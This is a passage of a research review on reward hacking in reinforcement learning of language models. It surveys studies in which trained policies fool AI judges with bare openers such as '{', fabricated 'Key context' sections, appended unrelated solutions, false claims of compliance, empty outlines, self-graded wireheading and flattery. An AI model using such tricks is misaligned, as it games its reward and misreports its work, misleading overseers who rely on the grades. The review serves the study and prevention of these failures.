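Newer judges are not always more robust. Qwen3.6-35B accepted "{" on 84.7% of the problems, compared with 69% for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen3.8-27B was much more robust, accepting only "Thought process:" and, on 0.4% of problems, "True". All the judges in this audit were open models, so the results may not apply to the closed models that many developers use for grading.

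The prompt can matter as much as the judge. Lyu and colleagues showed these models the reference answer and the response but not the question. Zhao and colleagues also tried a prompt without the question, worded differently, and Qwen2.5-7B then accepted "Thought process:" on only 12.1% of MATH problems. The problems differed too, but the same judge's false positive rate for the same two words was 12% in one test and 86% in the other, so the rate shouldn't be attributed to the judge alone. Huang and colleagues measured an average rate of only 1.2% for Qwen2.5-72B, using another prompt and 13 kinds of response that did not include bare openers.

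### Headings around wrong answers

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a policy that learned to present its answers differently. Su trained four base models with GRPO, each on four separate mixtures of tasks, for 16 runs in total. One mixture contained only HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, and GPT-4o compared each response to the reference answer. GPT-4o also graded the policies on SimpleQA, another set of factual questions, which none of them trained on.

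Fifteen of the sixteen runs looked normal. The exception was Qwen3-4B trained on HotpotQA alone. The share of its SimpleQA answers that GPT-4o judged correct stayed near 5% for about 400 steps, then jumped to about 95%. On HotpotQA, the share rose from about 30% to about 95% over the same period.

Su then checked whether the responses contained the reference answer, or at least its significant words. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the policy's responses correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. (Su doesn't explain why 31.3% is so far below the 95% on the training chart.) Of the 47 responses that GPT-4o marked correct, about 40, or 85%, did not contain the reference answer. Su calls this share the *phantom rate*. On HotpotQA it was about 74%.

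Checking for matching words can miss a correct paraphrase. But Qwen3-4B scored 8.0% on the same check before training, so there was no sign that it had learned any of the answers.

A judge that guesses at random could also produce wrong approvals, so Su had GPT-4o grade the same responses five times. The SimpleQA score averaged 33.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, and 95–97% of the responses got the same grade every time. This consistency matters for training because, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders, random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a policy can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse.

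The policy learned to write longer responses filled with headings, bold type and bullet points, arranged in blocks labeled "Key context:", "Clarification:" and "Final Answer:". On HotpotQA, 59% of its responses had third-level headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had a "Key context" section, compared with at most 13%.

Su says that none of this changed the factual content, but also describes the "Key context" sections as fabricated. If so, the sections changed more than the style. An invented background fact can make a wrong answer look better supported, and deleting only the heading would leave it in place.

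To test the effect of layout separately, Su had GPT-4o add headings, bullets and structure to responses from several policies without changing the answers, then repeated the experiment with GPT-5 doing the rewriting. The table shows the share of responses that GPT-4o marked correct.

| Policy (all Qwen3-4B) | Test set | Original | Rewritten by GPT-4o | Rewritten by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
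| Mixed tasks | SimpleQA | 4.7% | 16.7% | 22.0% |
| HotpotQA only | SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Before training | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Mixed tasks | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| HotpotQA only | HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

For the policies that had not learned the exploit, rewriting raised the score by 7 to 17 points. Su concludes that GPT-4o gives structured answers higher scores in general, and that the HotpotQA-only policy had little to gain because it had already learned the layout that GPT-4o scored highest.

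Three of the four results for that policy fit this account. The exception is the SimpleQA score after GPT-4o's rewriting, which rose by 10.0 points, nearly as much as for the other policies. With 150 questions, a 4-point drop is a difference of only six responses.

A more serious worry about the gains is that GPT-4o and GPT-5, which have far more factual knowledge than Qwen3-4B, could have added correct details to the answers while tidying them up. That would explain why the gains were larger with GPT-5, but so would better formatting. Reference-match rates for the rewritten responses would help separate the two explanations, but Su does not report them. Using a simple program to add the same headings to every response would avoid the problem.

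The policy that Zhao and colleagues trained stopped giving answers, and its responses suddenly fell to 30 tokens, which is hard to miss on a chart of response lengths. Su's policy kept answering, mostly wrongly, in longer responses with neat sections that could easily pass for an improvement. Su became suspicious only because the score on questions outside the training set had risen so abruptly. Su later switched to a much shorter judge prompt and has not seen the exploit since.

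### A correct solution to a different problem

Policies can also learn to add text that is correct but unrelated to the problem. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model against AI judges that checked solutions without a reference answer. Two of the three judges checked each solution step by step before giving a verdict, and the third gave only a verdict. Without format rules, the policy learned to attempt the problem, give an answer, and then add an unrelated problem with its correct solution.

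In one example, a woman named Aya walks 9 kilometers at an unknown speed and then stops at a coffee shop, and the question is how many minutes the outing takes if she walks slightly faster. The policy worked out her original speed, 2.5 kilometers per hour, and gave that as its answer instead of the correct 204 minutes. It then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −1/2 and repeated the same exercise. It received a reward of 1.0.

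With the two step-by-step judges, the average reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps. With the verdict-only judge, training looked normal until about step 400 and then collapsed. Accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero with all three judges. The exploit depended on the judge reading the whole response, and a rule against any text after the answer helped stop it.

The appended problem meets the removal test, but an audit that submits only bare openers and punctuation marks would miss it. Such an audit would also have missed the exploit in *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out tasks with software tools. During reinforcement learning, an agent learned to embed strings of increasingly complex code in its actions, and the AI judge then passed wrong actions.

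### Why most runs never found the exploit

Fifteen of Su's 16 runs never took off, and Huang and colleagues saw no exploitation of the judge that they had left untrained. Lyu and colleagues set out to predict which weaknesses a policy will find. They combine the two conditions for a phrase to spread, that the policy writes it and the judge rewards it, into one number:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

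Here $N$ is the number of responses per step, $\hat{p}$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that consist of the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false positive rate for the pattern. The result is the expected number of rewards for the pattern per step at the start of training.

Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, naturally matched any of the 14 patterns. At 256 responses per step, the exposure would be below 0.03 accepted matches per step even if a judge accepted every match. The policy found no exploit in three control runs of 300 steps against a vulnerable judge.

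Lyu and colleagues therefore raised the rates by mixing the patterns into the examples they used to fine-tune the policy before reinforcement learning. Exploitation then occurred in 12 of 33 runs. In all 12, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure, but it had the highest false positive rate in only six.

In two smaller runs, the judge was Qwen2.5-7B, which accepted "{" on 69% of problems and "Thought process:" on 86%. After fine-tuning, the policy in one run wrote "{" in 2.46% of its responses and "Thought process:" in 0.66%. These rates gave exposures of 4.33 and 1.46. As predicted, "{" took hold first, at step 40. "Thought process:" took hold ten steps later and had replaced "{" by the end of the run.

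The reversal happens because GRPO compares responses within a group. Once "{" fills most of a group, the group's average reward approaches 0.69. GRPO then reinforces a response only if the judge accepts it more often than that, as it does with "Thought process:". The same replacement happened in the other run of the pair, but "Thought process:" became common only at step 170.

Exploitation occurred in 12 runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 runs on easy problems. The judges that could be fooled accepted 19–23% of early responses to the hard problems and 61–67% of those to the easy ones. An accepted exploit had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems but only 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones, because there it competed with many correct answers. The mix of sources differed between the hard and easy problems, but the difference in advantage held within a single source.

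Exposure also helps explain why the policy in Huang and colleagues' study exploited the fine-tuned judge but not the original. They guessed that the policy was too weak to exploit the original judge. Lyu and colleagues trained one small policy against both judges and found that the fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one of three. Fine-tuning had apparently made the judge better on ordinary answers but much worse on empty ones.

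Su's sweep is harder to explain. Four of the 16 runs trained only on mathematics, where a rule checked the answers and headings did not raise the reward. In eight others, HotpotQA made up 40–45% of the data, so the layout could get a more favorable judgment from GPT-4o on less than half of the prompts. The remaining four trained on HotpotQA alone, and only the Qwen3-4B run learned the exploit. Su reports one run for each combination, so the result could reflect something about that model or chance.

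The choice of policy model also matters in other settings. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of different sizes with LFM2 24B as the judge. On difficult medical questions, the 8-billion-parameter policy ended above its starting score, while the 1.7-billion-parameter one ended well below its own. They did not investigate the cause, so this may have been a different kind of failure.

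Rarity can't be the whole explanation for Su's other runs. Some of those policies used headings in as many as 22% of their responses, far more often than Lyu and colleagues' policy wrote "{". The difference is probably in how much each use paid. Lyu and colleagues estimate the average advantage of a pattern from its acceptance rate and the rate $q_0$ for the starting policy's responses:

$$\frac{\text{FPR} - q_0}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}$$

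For "Thought process:" in the example above, with $q_0$ at about 0.21, this comes to about 1.6. Su's rewriting raised GPT-4o's acceptance of the untrained policy's HotpotQA answers from 24.0% to between 31.3% and 36.0%, which gives only 0.17 to 0.28. Ordinary headings would therefore spread slowly. The jump near step 400 suggests that Qwen3-4B found a combination, perhaps headings with invented context, that GPT-4o accepted much more often than headings alone.

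The opposite question is how the policy in the collapse that started this line of work found a bare opener at all. Zhao and colleagues' run produced at most 120,000 responses. If their policy had written empty responses as rarely as the one that Lyu and colleagues tested, the entire run would have contained only about 13 without reinforcement. Their policy was a base model, with no training to follow instructions. Such models may stop after an opener more often, but Zhao and colleagues don't report how often theirs did so at the start.

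## When do policies learn to vouch for their own answers?

Self-certification is the best documented kind of reward-inflating phrase. Policies have learned it when trained against both reward models and AI judges, in creative writing, instruction following and science. It has mostly appeared where the scorer read the answer but had nothing to check its claims against.

### Early reports

The policy that wrote "all instructions are followed" in the *AdvancedIF* experiments was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The problem was worse when the judge was the same model with only a grading prompt. That judge had an F1 score of 0.515 against expert graders, where 1 would be complete agreement, and fine-tuning on expert grades raised the score to 0.728. Because the reward was all or nothing, a claim that got the judge to overlook a response's only failed criterion raised the reward from 0 to 1.

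Two published responses to the same prompt illustrate the habit. The prompt asked for an invitation to a dragon-themed birthday party with only five exclamation points. The policy trained against the untuned judge wrote the invitation, added a muddled tally of its exclamation points, and then rewrote the text repeatedly, labeling one version "Revised to meet 5 exclamation points". The policy trained against the fine-tuned judge stopped after the invitation, although it had used more than five exclamation points.

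The other prompt asked for number jokes for a kindergarten class, about half of them involving fruits or vegetables. The response came from a run without the criteria meant to discourage self-evaluation. After most of the jokes, the policy added a note listing the requirements that the joke met. It then claimed that about half the jokes discussed fruits and vegetables, when four of the five did.

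Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, found the same habit while training Qwen3-30B-A3B with rubric rewards. They examined responses with unusually high rewards and found two recurring patterns, praise for the user's question and praise for the response itself. Their instructions for detecting self-praise include the example "The following content is a well-structured and comprehensive response." Other examples begin with "Note:" or a bold label such as "Tone:", as if to address the grader's criteria.

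Neither study reports how often these claims appeared. *AdvancedIF* reports the problem early in the project, while Huang, Zhuang and colleagues report it in the first stages of training. Neither gives a step count to compare with the late onset of self-praise in the runs with a planted bias.

### Self-praise under more accurate scorers

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, measured how much text a policy spent on justifying or praising its own work. They trained Qwen3-32B-Base on Chinese creative writing in two ways. One run used GRPO with a reward model that gave each response a single number. The other used an AI judge that critiqued two responses side by side, and an update rule that rewarded a response for beating another chosen at random from its group.

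Responses from the policy trained with the reward model averaged 1,872 in length, of which 417 (22%) was explanation of this kind. With the AI judge, the averages were 1,292 and 58 (about 4%). Explanations therefore made up more than three-fifths of the difference in length. The scorer and the update rule both changed, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

The reward model was more accurate than the AI judge on ordinary tests, picking the preferred response in 64.7% of creative writing pairs compared with 57.5%. Public benchmarks also failed to reveal the problem. Some responses from the policy trained with the reward model had degenerated into gibberish, yet it scored 8.87 on WritingBench, compared with 8.29 for the other policy. On a private test, where a separate reward model tracked human ratings closely, it scored 2.83 and the other policy scored 3.84.

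In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained the same policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GRPO each time and changed only the scorer. They then tested the trained policies on the 541 prompts of IFEval, whose instructions a program can check. Two of the scorers, Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM, write a rubric for the prompt and compare two responses against it. The third, ReVeR, which has two versions, grades each response separately and can run a short program to check details such as word counts.

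| Scorer during training | Responses ending in a summary or self-assessment | Of these, explicit claims of compliance | IFEval accuracy, strict | IFEval accuracy, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 10 | 1 | 72.1% | 74.5% |
| Rubric-RM | 17 | 1 | 75.0% | 78.6% |
| Rubric-ARM | 133 | 56 | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| ReVeR | At most 23 | At most 2 | 76.0% | 79.1–79.7% |

Only the policy from the Rubric-ARM run vouched for its own answers to any real extent. Rubric-ARM was again the stronger scorer, averaging 66.3% across eleven sets of preference tests, compared with 63.9% for Rubric-RM.

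The two accuracy columns suggest how the self-assessments hurt the policy's performance. IFEval's loose score counts a response as correct if it passes after a program strips its first line, its last line or its markup. The Rubric-ARM policy's loose score was slightly higher than the untrained model's, but its strict score fell by 8.7 points. Much of the strict loss may therefore come from the added text, which can push a response over a word limit or displace a required last sentence. In such cases, deleting the self-assessment would improve the answer. The loose score can't confirm this explanation, because stripping lines or markup can also remove other formatting errors.

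On Arena-Hard, which uses an AI judge, the Rubric-ARM policy scored 62.0 without an adjustment for style, up from 52.9 before training. With the adjustment, the gain was 2.5 points instead of 9.1.

Liu and Wang point out that a judge without tools can check a claim of compliance only by reading the response, whereas a program that counts words gets the same number whatever the response claims. The lack of tools can't be the whole explanation, because Rubric-RM has none either, and the policy trained with it claimed compliance once in 541 responses. Something specific to Rubric-ARM, or chance in a single run, must account for the difference.

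Long training may also be a factor. In *Generative RLHF-V*, Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2025) worked with models that handle both images and text. They over-trained a policy against a judge that they had also over-trained, and the policy learned to praise its own answers. It earned high rewards and exceptionally high scores on benchmarks that use an AI judge. They call this an overfitting setting on the project page, so it is evidence of what a policy can learn under heavy optimization, but weaker evidence about ordinary runs.

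### One judge, two ways of preparing the policy

The experiment that produced the missing Boltzmann derivation gives the most detailed account of self-certification. Wang, Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on RubricHub Science, a set of scientific and technical questions with weighted criteria for what each answer should contain. The judge, Qwen3-32B, had to mark every criterion true or false without explanation, so it never had to point to the text that met a criterion.

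Before reinforcement learning, the researchers prepared the policy in one of two ways. Both used a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, as a teacher with access to the rubric $c$. The policy received only the question $x$.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the teacher wrote four complete answers to each question, and the policy learned to reproduce them. For a teacher's answer $y^*$, the policy minimized

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

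In on-policy distillation, the policy wrote the answer $y$ itself. At each token, the teacher read the unfinished answer and gave its own probabilities for what should come next, and the policy moved toward those probabilities by minimizing

$$\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

SFT teaches the policy whole answers, including any closing remarks about how good the answer is. Distillation adjusts the policy's own sentences one token at a time. After either method, the policy went through the same kind of reinforcement learning, with the same judge and eight responses per question.

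After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the researchers searched the responses for mentions of the rubric and for statements about the response's own correctness, structure or length. The search flagged 75.2% of responses from the SFT run (3,082 of 4,096) and 1.7% of those from the distillation run.

Qwen3-32B then regraded the flagged responses under stricter instructions, which gave no credit for bare claims and required it to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met. A final check removed credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading or a request for an answer. The SFT run's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, and the distillation run's from 0.894 to 0.889.

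Unflagged responses kept their scores, so the flagged responses in the SFT run must have lost about 0.57 each on average. The new instructions alone brought the average down to 0.422, which accounts for almost all of the loss. The same model could distinguish claims from content fairly well once its prompt required it.

The Boltzmann answer also included the claim that it was "at least 7000 words long". This was almost certainly false, because the judge's context held 8,192 tokens, which is normally too few for 7,000 English words. A response to the same question from the distillation run contained the formulas and scored 0.648, while the Boltzmann answer, which announced formulas without giving them, scored 1.000.

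By this stage, the judge was also giving all eight responses full credit in 41.2% of the SFT run's groups. Apart from length penalties and other minor terms, those groups gave the policy no incentive to derive an answer rather than just claim to have derived it.

The distillation run's 0.889 deserves some caution because the search covered only certain wordings, so a response that misled the judge in some other way would have kept its original score. A separate evaluation avoided this problem by having GPT-4o-mini grade every answer to 500 held-out questions and telling it to ignore unsupported claims.

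| Policy size | After SFT | After SFT and RL | After distillation | After distillation and RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 0.606 | 0.682 | 0.642 | 0.735 |
| 7 billion parameters | 0.682 | 0.815 | 0.705 | 0.829 |

The policies prepared by distillation still scored higher, but only by 0.053 and 0.014, far less than the gap between 0.889 and 0.404. The SFT policies even improved during reinforcement learning. The two evaluations used different judges and questions, and possibly different training steps, so their results don't contradict each other, but the size of the damage remains uncertain.

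### Outlines in place of answers

In another SFT run, Wang, Shi and colleagues dropped the teacher's instruction to maximize its total score under the rubric and asked it only to write a complete answer using the rubric.

During reinforcement learning, this policy began to write instructions for an answer instead of answering. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, including the role of wear leveling (spreading writes evenly across the drive), it told the reader to "Discuss the performance implications of defragmentation on SSDs" and to provide a quantitative example and a final answer. The judge gave this response 30 out of 30 points, even though it contained neither the explanation nor the example.

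The researchers flagged any response with at least five bullet points that opened with an instruction such as "Discuss" or "Provide". After 896 steps, this rule flagged 42.6% of responses, and regrading for actual content cut the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. Some flagged responses may have been legitimate, since a good answer to a practical question can also be a list of instructions. Few responses in the distillation run matched the rule, and regrading barely changed its scores.

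An outline contains no claim about its own quality, but it can be rewarded because of a similar weakness in the judge. If a criterion requires a quantitative example, a judge that matches wording can mark it as met because the outline contains the words "quantitative example". The removal test works poorly for outlines, as it does for master keys.

### Did the teacher supply the claims?

Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that the claims started with the teacher. The teacher saw the rubric and an instruction to maximize its score, so it may have mixed statements of compliance into otherwise real answers. SFT would have taught the policy to write these statements, and reinforcement learning would have amplified them whenever the judge took them as evidence of compliance. Distillation never trained the policy to reproduce a complete teacher answer, which may have kept the claims out.

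This fits the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, in which mixing a few exploits into the fine-tuning data was enough to start several of them. In the researchers' tests on HealthBench, the policies prepared by SFT also had lower token entropy, meaning that they produced a narrower range of continuations. Such policies should be less likely to find an exploit by chance, so their fine-tuning data is a natural place to look for the source.

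However, the teacher's prompt included an explicit instruction not to mention the rubric, points or scoring. A sentence like "The response meets the rubric criteria" would have broken that rule, but a remark that every section is clearly labeled would not. The researchers give no count of rule-breaking sentences in the teacher's answers, which would show whether it followed the instruction.

The comparison also lacks a crucial baseline. The researchers ran reinforcement learning on the original instruction-tuned model without either preparation, but don't report how often that policy vouched for itself. If it did so in 2% of responses, SFT probably introduced the habit, but if it did so in 60%, the more interesting finding would be that distillation suppressed it.

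A policy can learn to vouch for its own answers without first being fine-tuned on teacher text written to satisfy a rubric, though such text may speed up the learning or make the claims more common. Liu and Wang's policy had no such fine-tuning, and it claimed compliance in only 1 of 541 responses before reinforcement learning and 56 afterward. Such a low starting rate can be enough when batches are large. Wang, Shi and colleagues graded 4,096 responses at a time, and at a rate of 1 in 541, a batch of that size would contain seven or eight claims for the judge to reward.

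Another possible explanation is that empty claims could raise the distillation run's reward less, because its honest answers already scored well. The exploits that Lyu and colleagues studied took hold only on hard problems, where few correct answers competed with them. But before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o-mini's scores were only 0.036 and 0.023 higher after distillation than after SFT. A gap that small is unlikely to explain the difference between 1.7% and 75.2% by itself, though it could have contributed as the runs diverged.

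The comparison shows that a judge's weakness doesn't determine what a policy will learn. The same judge and reinforcement learning method led to widespread self-certification from one starting point and almost none from another. The outline run adds some support, since a second SFT policy found a different exploit. All of this evidence about exploits comes from one dataset, and the two preparations differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. A cleaner test would be to delete every self-description from the teacher's answers, repeat the SFT run and see whether the claims still appear.

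### When the policy's own grade is its reward

A policy that can talk a judge into a higher score has some control over its own reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) studied the case where that control is complete. *Wireheading* means tampering with the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. The term comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains stimulated themselves compulsively and ignored food.

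In their setup, the policy writes an answer and then a grade $g$ between 0 and 1 for that answer, and $g$ is the reward. Suppose that honest work earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$ on average, which is less than 1, while a policy can always award itself 1. Africa and Ting prove that the action of inflating the grade, $a_w$, then beats every honest action $a$ in every state $s$:

$$Q^*(s, a_w) - Q^*(s, a) \geq 1 - r_{\text{task}} > 0$$

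$Q^*$ is the expected total reward from taking the given action now and acting optimally afterward. The proof is short because inflating the grade earns the maximum reward at every step, so the policy cannot later recover the reward it loses by acting honestly.

To test this, they trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with REINFORCE for 500 rounds on three tasks: classifying movie reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing news articles in one sentence. Under the *Control* condition, the policy wrote no grade and an external measure of accuracy set the reward. Under *Honest*, the policy graded itself, but the external measure still set the reward. Under *Selfgrade*, the policy's grade was the reward. Honest and Selfgrade used identical prompts, so any difference between them comes from whether the policy's grade set the reward.

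On summarization, Llama's reward under Selfgrade rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. Under Control, both were about 0.20. This would be expected from the update rule, because each update applied to the answer as well as the grade, but the reward depended only on the grade and not on whether the answer did the task.

Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summarization, it was about 0.92 under Selfgrade and 0.55 under Honest, and the difference of roughly 0.37 is attributed to the policy's control over its reward. The 0.55 may exaggerate the policy's overconfidence, because the accuracy measure, ROUGE, counts words shared with a reference summary, and a decent one-sentence summary can share few of them.

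Inflation under Selfgrade was much lower on movie reviews, at about 0.20. Under Honest, it was near zero or negative on both reviews and arithmetic, where the right answer is clear. Africa and Ting suggest that policies start inflating their grades sooner on ambiguous tasks because honest work is less certain to earn a reward. Accuracy also limits inflation, since a policy that classifies 80% of reviews correctly can't inflate its grade by more than 0.20.

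Policies that inflated their own grades sometimes kept doing the task. Under Selfgrade, Mistral-7B gave itself higher grades than it had earned but still solved about 75% of the arithmetic problems.

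## Do policies also learn disclaimers, praise and claims about who is speaking?

Policies have learned stock phrases of comfort and disclaimers in training, and OpenAI has blamed a sudden increase in ChatGPT's flattery on a change to its reward signals. For claims about who is speaking, the evidence comes only from reward models. A sentence like "I am a woman." can raise a reward model's score, but the researchers who measured this didn't train a policy against that model.

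### Stock comfort in over-trained models

The earliest of these reports is *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers had a language model compare pairs of responses against written principles. They trained a reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human judgments of helpfulness, then used its scores as the reward for training the policy.

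When training went on too long, the policy added boilerplate to its answers to most red-teaming prompts, which testers write to provoke harmful output. One stock line was "you are valid, valued, and cared for". One prompt asked whether white people are superior to other races. The policy correctly answered that the idea is false and harmful, then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are," and offered to listen. Nothing in the question suggested distress, so the answer would have been just as good without the reassurance.

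Bai and colleagues don't report how often each line appeared or which comparisons taught the reward model to favor it. But one of their remedies suggests that overconfident labels made the problem worse. When the comparing model reasoned step by step before choosing, its preferences were close to 0% or 100%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a label of 99% trains the reward model toward a score gap of ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6, even if one response is only slightly better. The researchers limited these labels to between 40% and 60%, which caps the target gap at ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Without the limit, the policy learned more extreme responses. They also rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction. They judged these changes mostly by reading the outputs, so the effect on the boilerplate is unknown.

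Anthropic's earlier models had a different stock line for sensitive topics, "I can't answer that". The researchers suspected this came from their labeling instructions, which asked workers to choose the more harmless response. Few responses are more harmless than an empty refusal. They later told workers to prefer answers that explained the problem. The policy trained on the old labels got worse by that standard late in training, probably because it was becoming more evasive.

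### Disclaimers that the rubric asks for

With a rubric reward, a stock line can earn points even when the judge makes no error, because a criterion may require that line. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts by what they check. Criteria for safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider before acting, carried 8.4% of the weight. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct met each kind of criterion before and after reinforcement learning on medical questions.

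| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before | Met after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | +34.9 |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | +23.4 |
| List of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | +18.1 |
| Specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | +12.5 |
| Style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | +5.7 |
| Absence of errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | +2.9 |
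| Absence of other unwanted content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −6.3 |

Disclaimers improved the most. Multiplying their weight by their gain gives about 2.9 points of the 13.5-point rise in the total score, so more than a fifth of the improvement came from less than a tenth of the weight. This is what one would expect if the policy learned whatever raised its score most easily, because the same sentence about seeing a doctor fits thousands of questions, while a specific fact usually helps with only one.

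It's less clear whether the disclaimers were padding. Judges who did not see the rubric rated the safety of the answers at 5.76 out of 7 before training and 5.61 after. On HealthBench, where disclaimers carry 18.6% of the weight, the rating barely changed, from 5.11 to 5.14. These ratings should have risen if the added advice had made the answers much safer, but the trained policy also wrote longer answers with more false claims, which could have canceled out a real benefit. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational, and they didn't delete the disclaimers and regrade the answers, so the results show that training produced many more disclaimers but not how many were unnecessary.

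A policy can also learn to add the disclaimer where no criterion rewards it. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Eat Your Precision* that a reward for covering a list of wanted content measures recall, so it ignores anything else in the answer. Suppose one question in five has a disclaimer criterion worth 10% of the rubric, and the policy can't tell which questions these are. If it adds the disclaimer to every answer, it gains 0.02 per answer on average. In the other four-fifths of answers, the disclaimer is useless but doesn't lower the reward.

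Ryu and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on medical questions with a reward of this kind. A judge without the rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 10.6% of the time. That figure reflects every kind of unnecessary or incorrect content, so disclaimers may account for little of it. They also say that an earlier checklist-based method produced wordy preambles, so its developers added criteria against off-topic text.

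Policies easily learn stock phrases of comfort when a scorer consistently rewards them. In the runs with a planted bias, they learned to offer blessings on HealthBench sooner than any other habit.

### Praise of the user

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues found praise of the user's question alongside self-praise. The best-known case of such praise is an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

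OpenAI traced the change to its rewards. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI said that the update's changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback for responses that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

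A new reward can change what a policy learns even if the old one stays exactly the same. Suppose the main reward takes off 0.1 for a needless compliment, and the ratings add 0.3. If the ratings count with a weight of $\lambda$, the compliment changes the total by

$$-0.1 + 0.3\lambda$$

Praise raises the reward when $\lambda$ exceeds one-third. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a reward that is useful in most respects could favor flattery.

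User ratings may also favor praise more than the usual comparisons do, because the person giving the rating is the one being complimented. The people who showed no preference for sycophantic answers in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment were judging replies to questions they hadn't asked. They might have rated praise for their own questions more highly. This is a guess, since OpenAI's explanation does not compare ratings with and without compliments. Most of the behavior OpenAI listed also changed the substance of the advice, so the episode provides little evidence about how many removable compliments the model had learned.

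OpenAI's later investigation of the word "goblin" is better evidence that a reward caused a verbal habit. It began after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. When OpenAI checked for verbal tics, it found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. After the release of GPT-5.4, the company found that the "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

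That concentration didn't by itself show that the reward caused it, because the personality's instructions also asked for playful language. Comparing outputs for the same problem gave stronger evidence, since the Nerdy reward tended to favor the ones that mentioned goblins or gremlins. This comparison is still weaker than a removal test, because an output that mentions a goblin may be more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. Replacing only the creature words and rescoring the text would separate their effect from that of the playful style. The same check on GPT-4o's compliments would show how much they raised the thumbs-up reward.

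### Prefixes about the speaker

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, tested whether a statement of identity changes a comment's score. They trained reward models on Reddit advice threads, using upvotes to decide which of two comments readers preferred. They then gave a reward model two copies of the same comment, one with an added opening sentence such as "I am a woman." An unbiased model would choose each copy half the time.

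In a second test, the two comments differed in quality, and the researchers measured how much adding a prefix to one of them changed the reward model's accuracy. The table shows the results for the Llama 2 7B reward model on legal advice. Without prefixes, it picked the preferred comment about 79% of the time.

| Prefix | Wins against the same comment with no prefix | Accuracy change with the prefix on the better comment | Accuracy change with the prefix on the worse comment |
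|---|---|---|---|
| "I am a woman." | 98.8% | +9.0 points | −18.0 points |
| "I am a man." | 93.0% | +1.6 points | −3.7 points |
| "I am black." | 99.4% | +8.0 points | −15.2 points |
| "I am hispanic." | 94.7% | +7.3 points | −11.6 points |
| "I am white." | 90.6% | +0.8 points | −4.7 points |

When two comments were otherwise identical, the one with a prefix was almost always preferred, whichever of the five prefixes it had. The prefixes differed in how often they made a worse comment beat a better one. "I am a man." rarely did, so its bonus must usually have been small. "I am a woman." cut accuracy from 79% to about 61%. On a forum about human resources, putting "I am a man." on the better comment and "I am a woman." on the worse one reduced accuracy to 47%, which is worse than guessing.

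The experiment has no neutral prefix, such as "I am at home.", so some of the advantage over a bare comment could come from a general preference for short first-person openings. But that preference can't explain why "I am a woman." beat "I am a man." in 90.5% of comparisons, since the two sentences have the same form.

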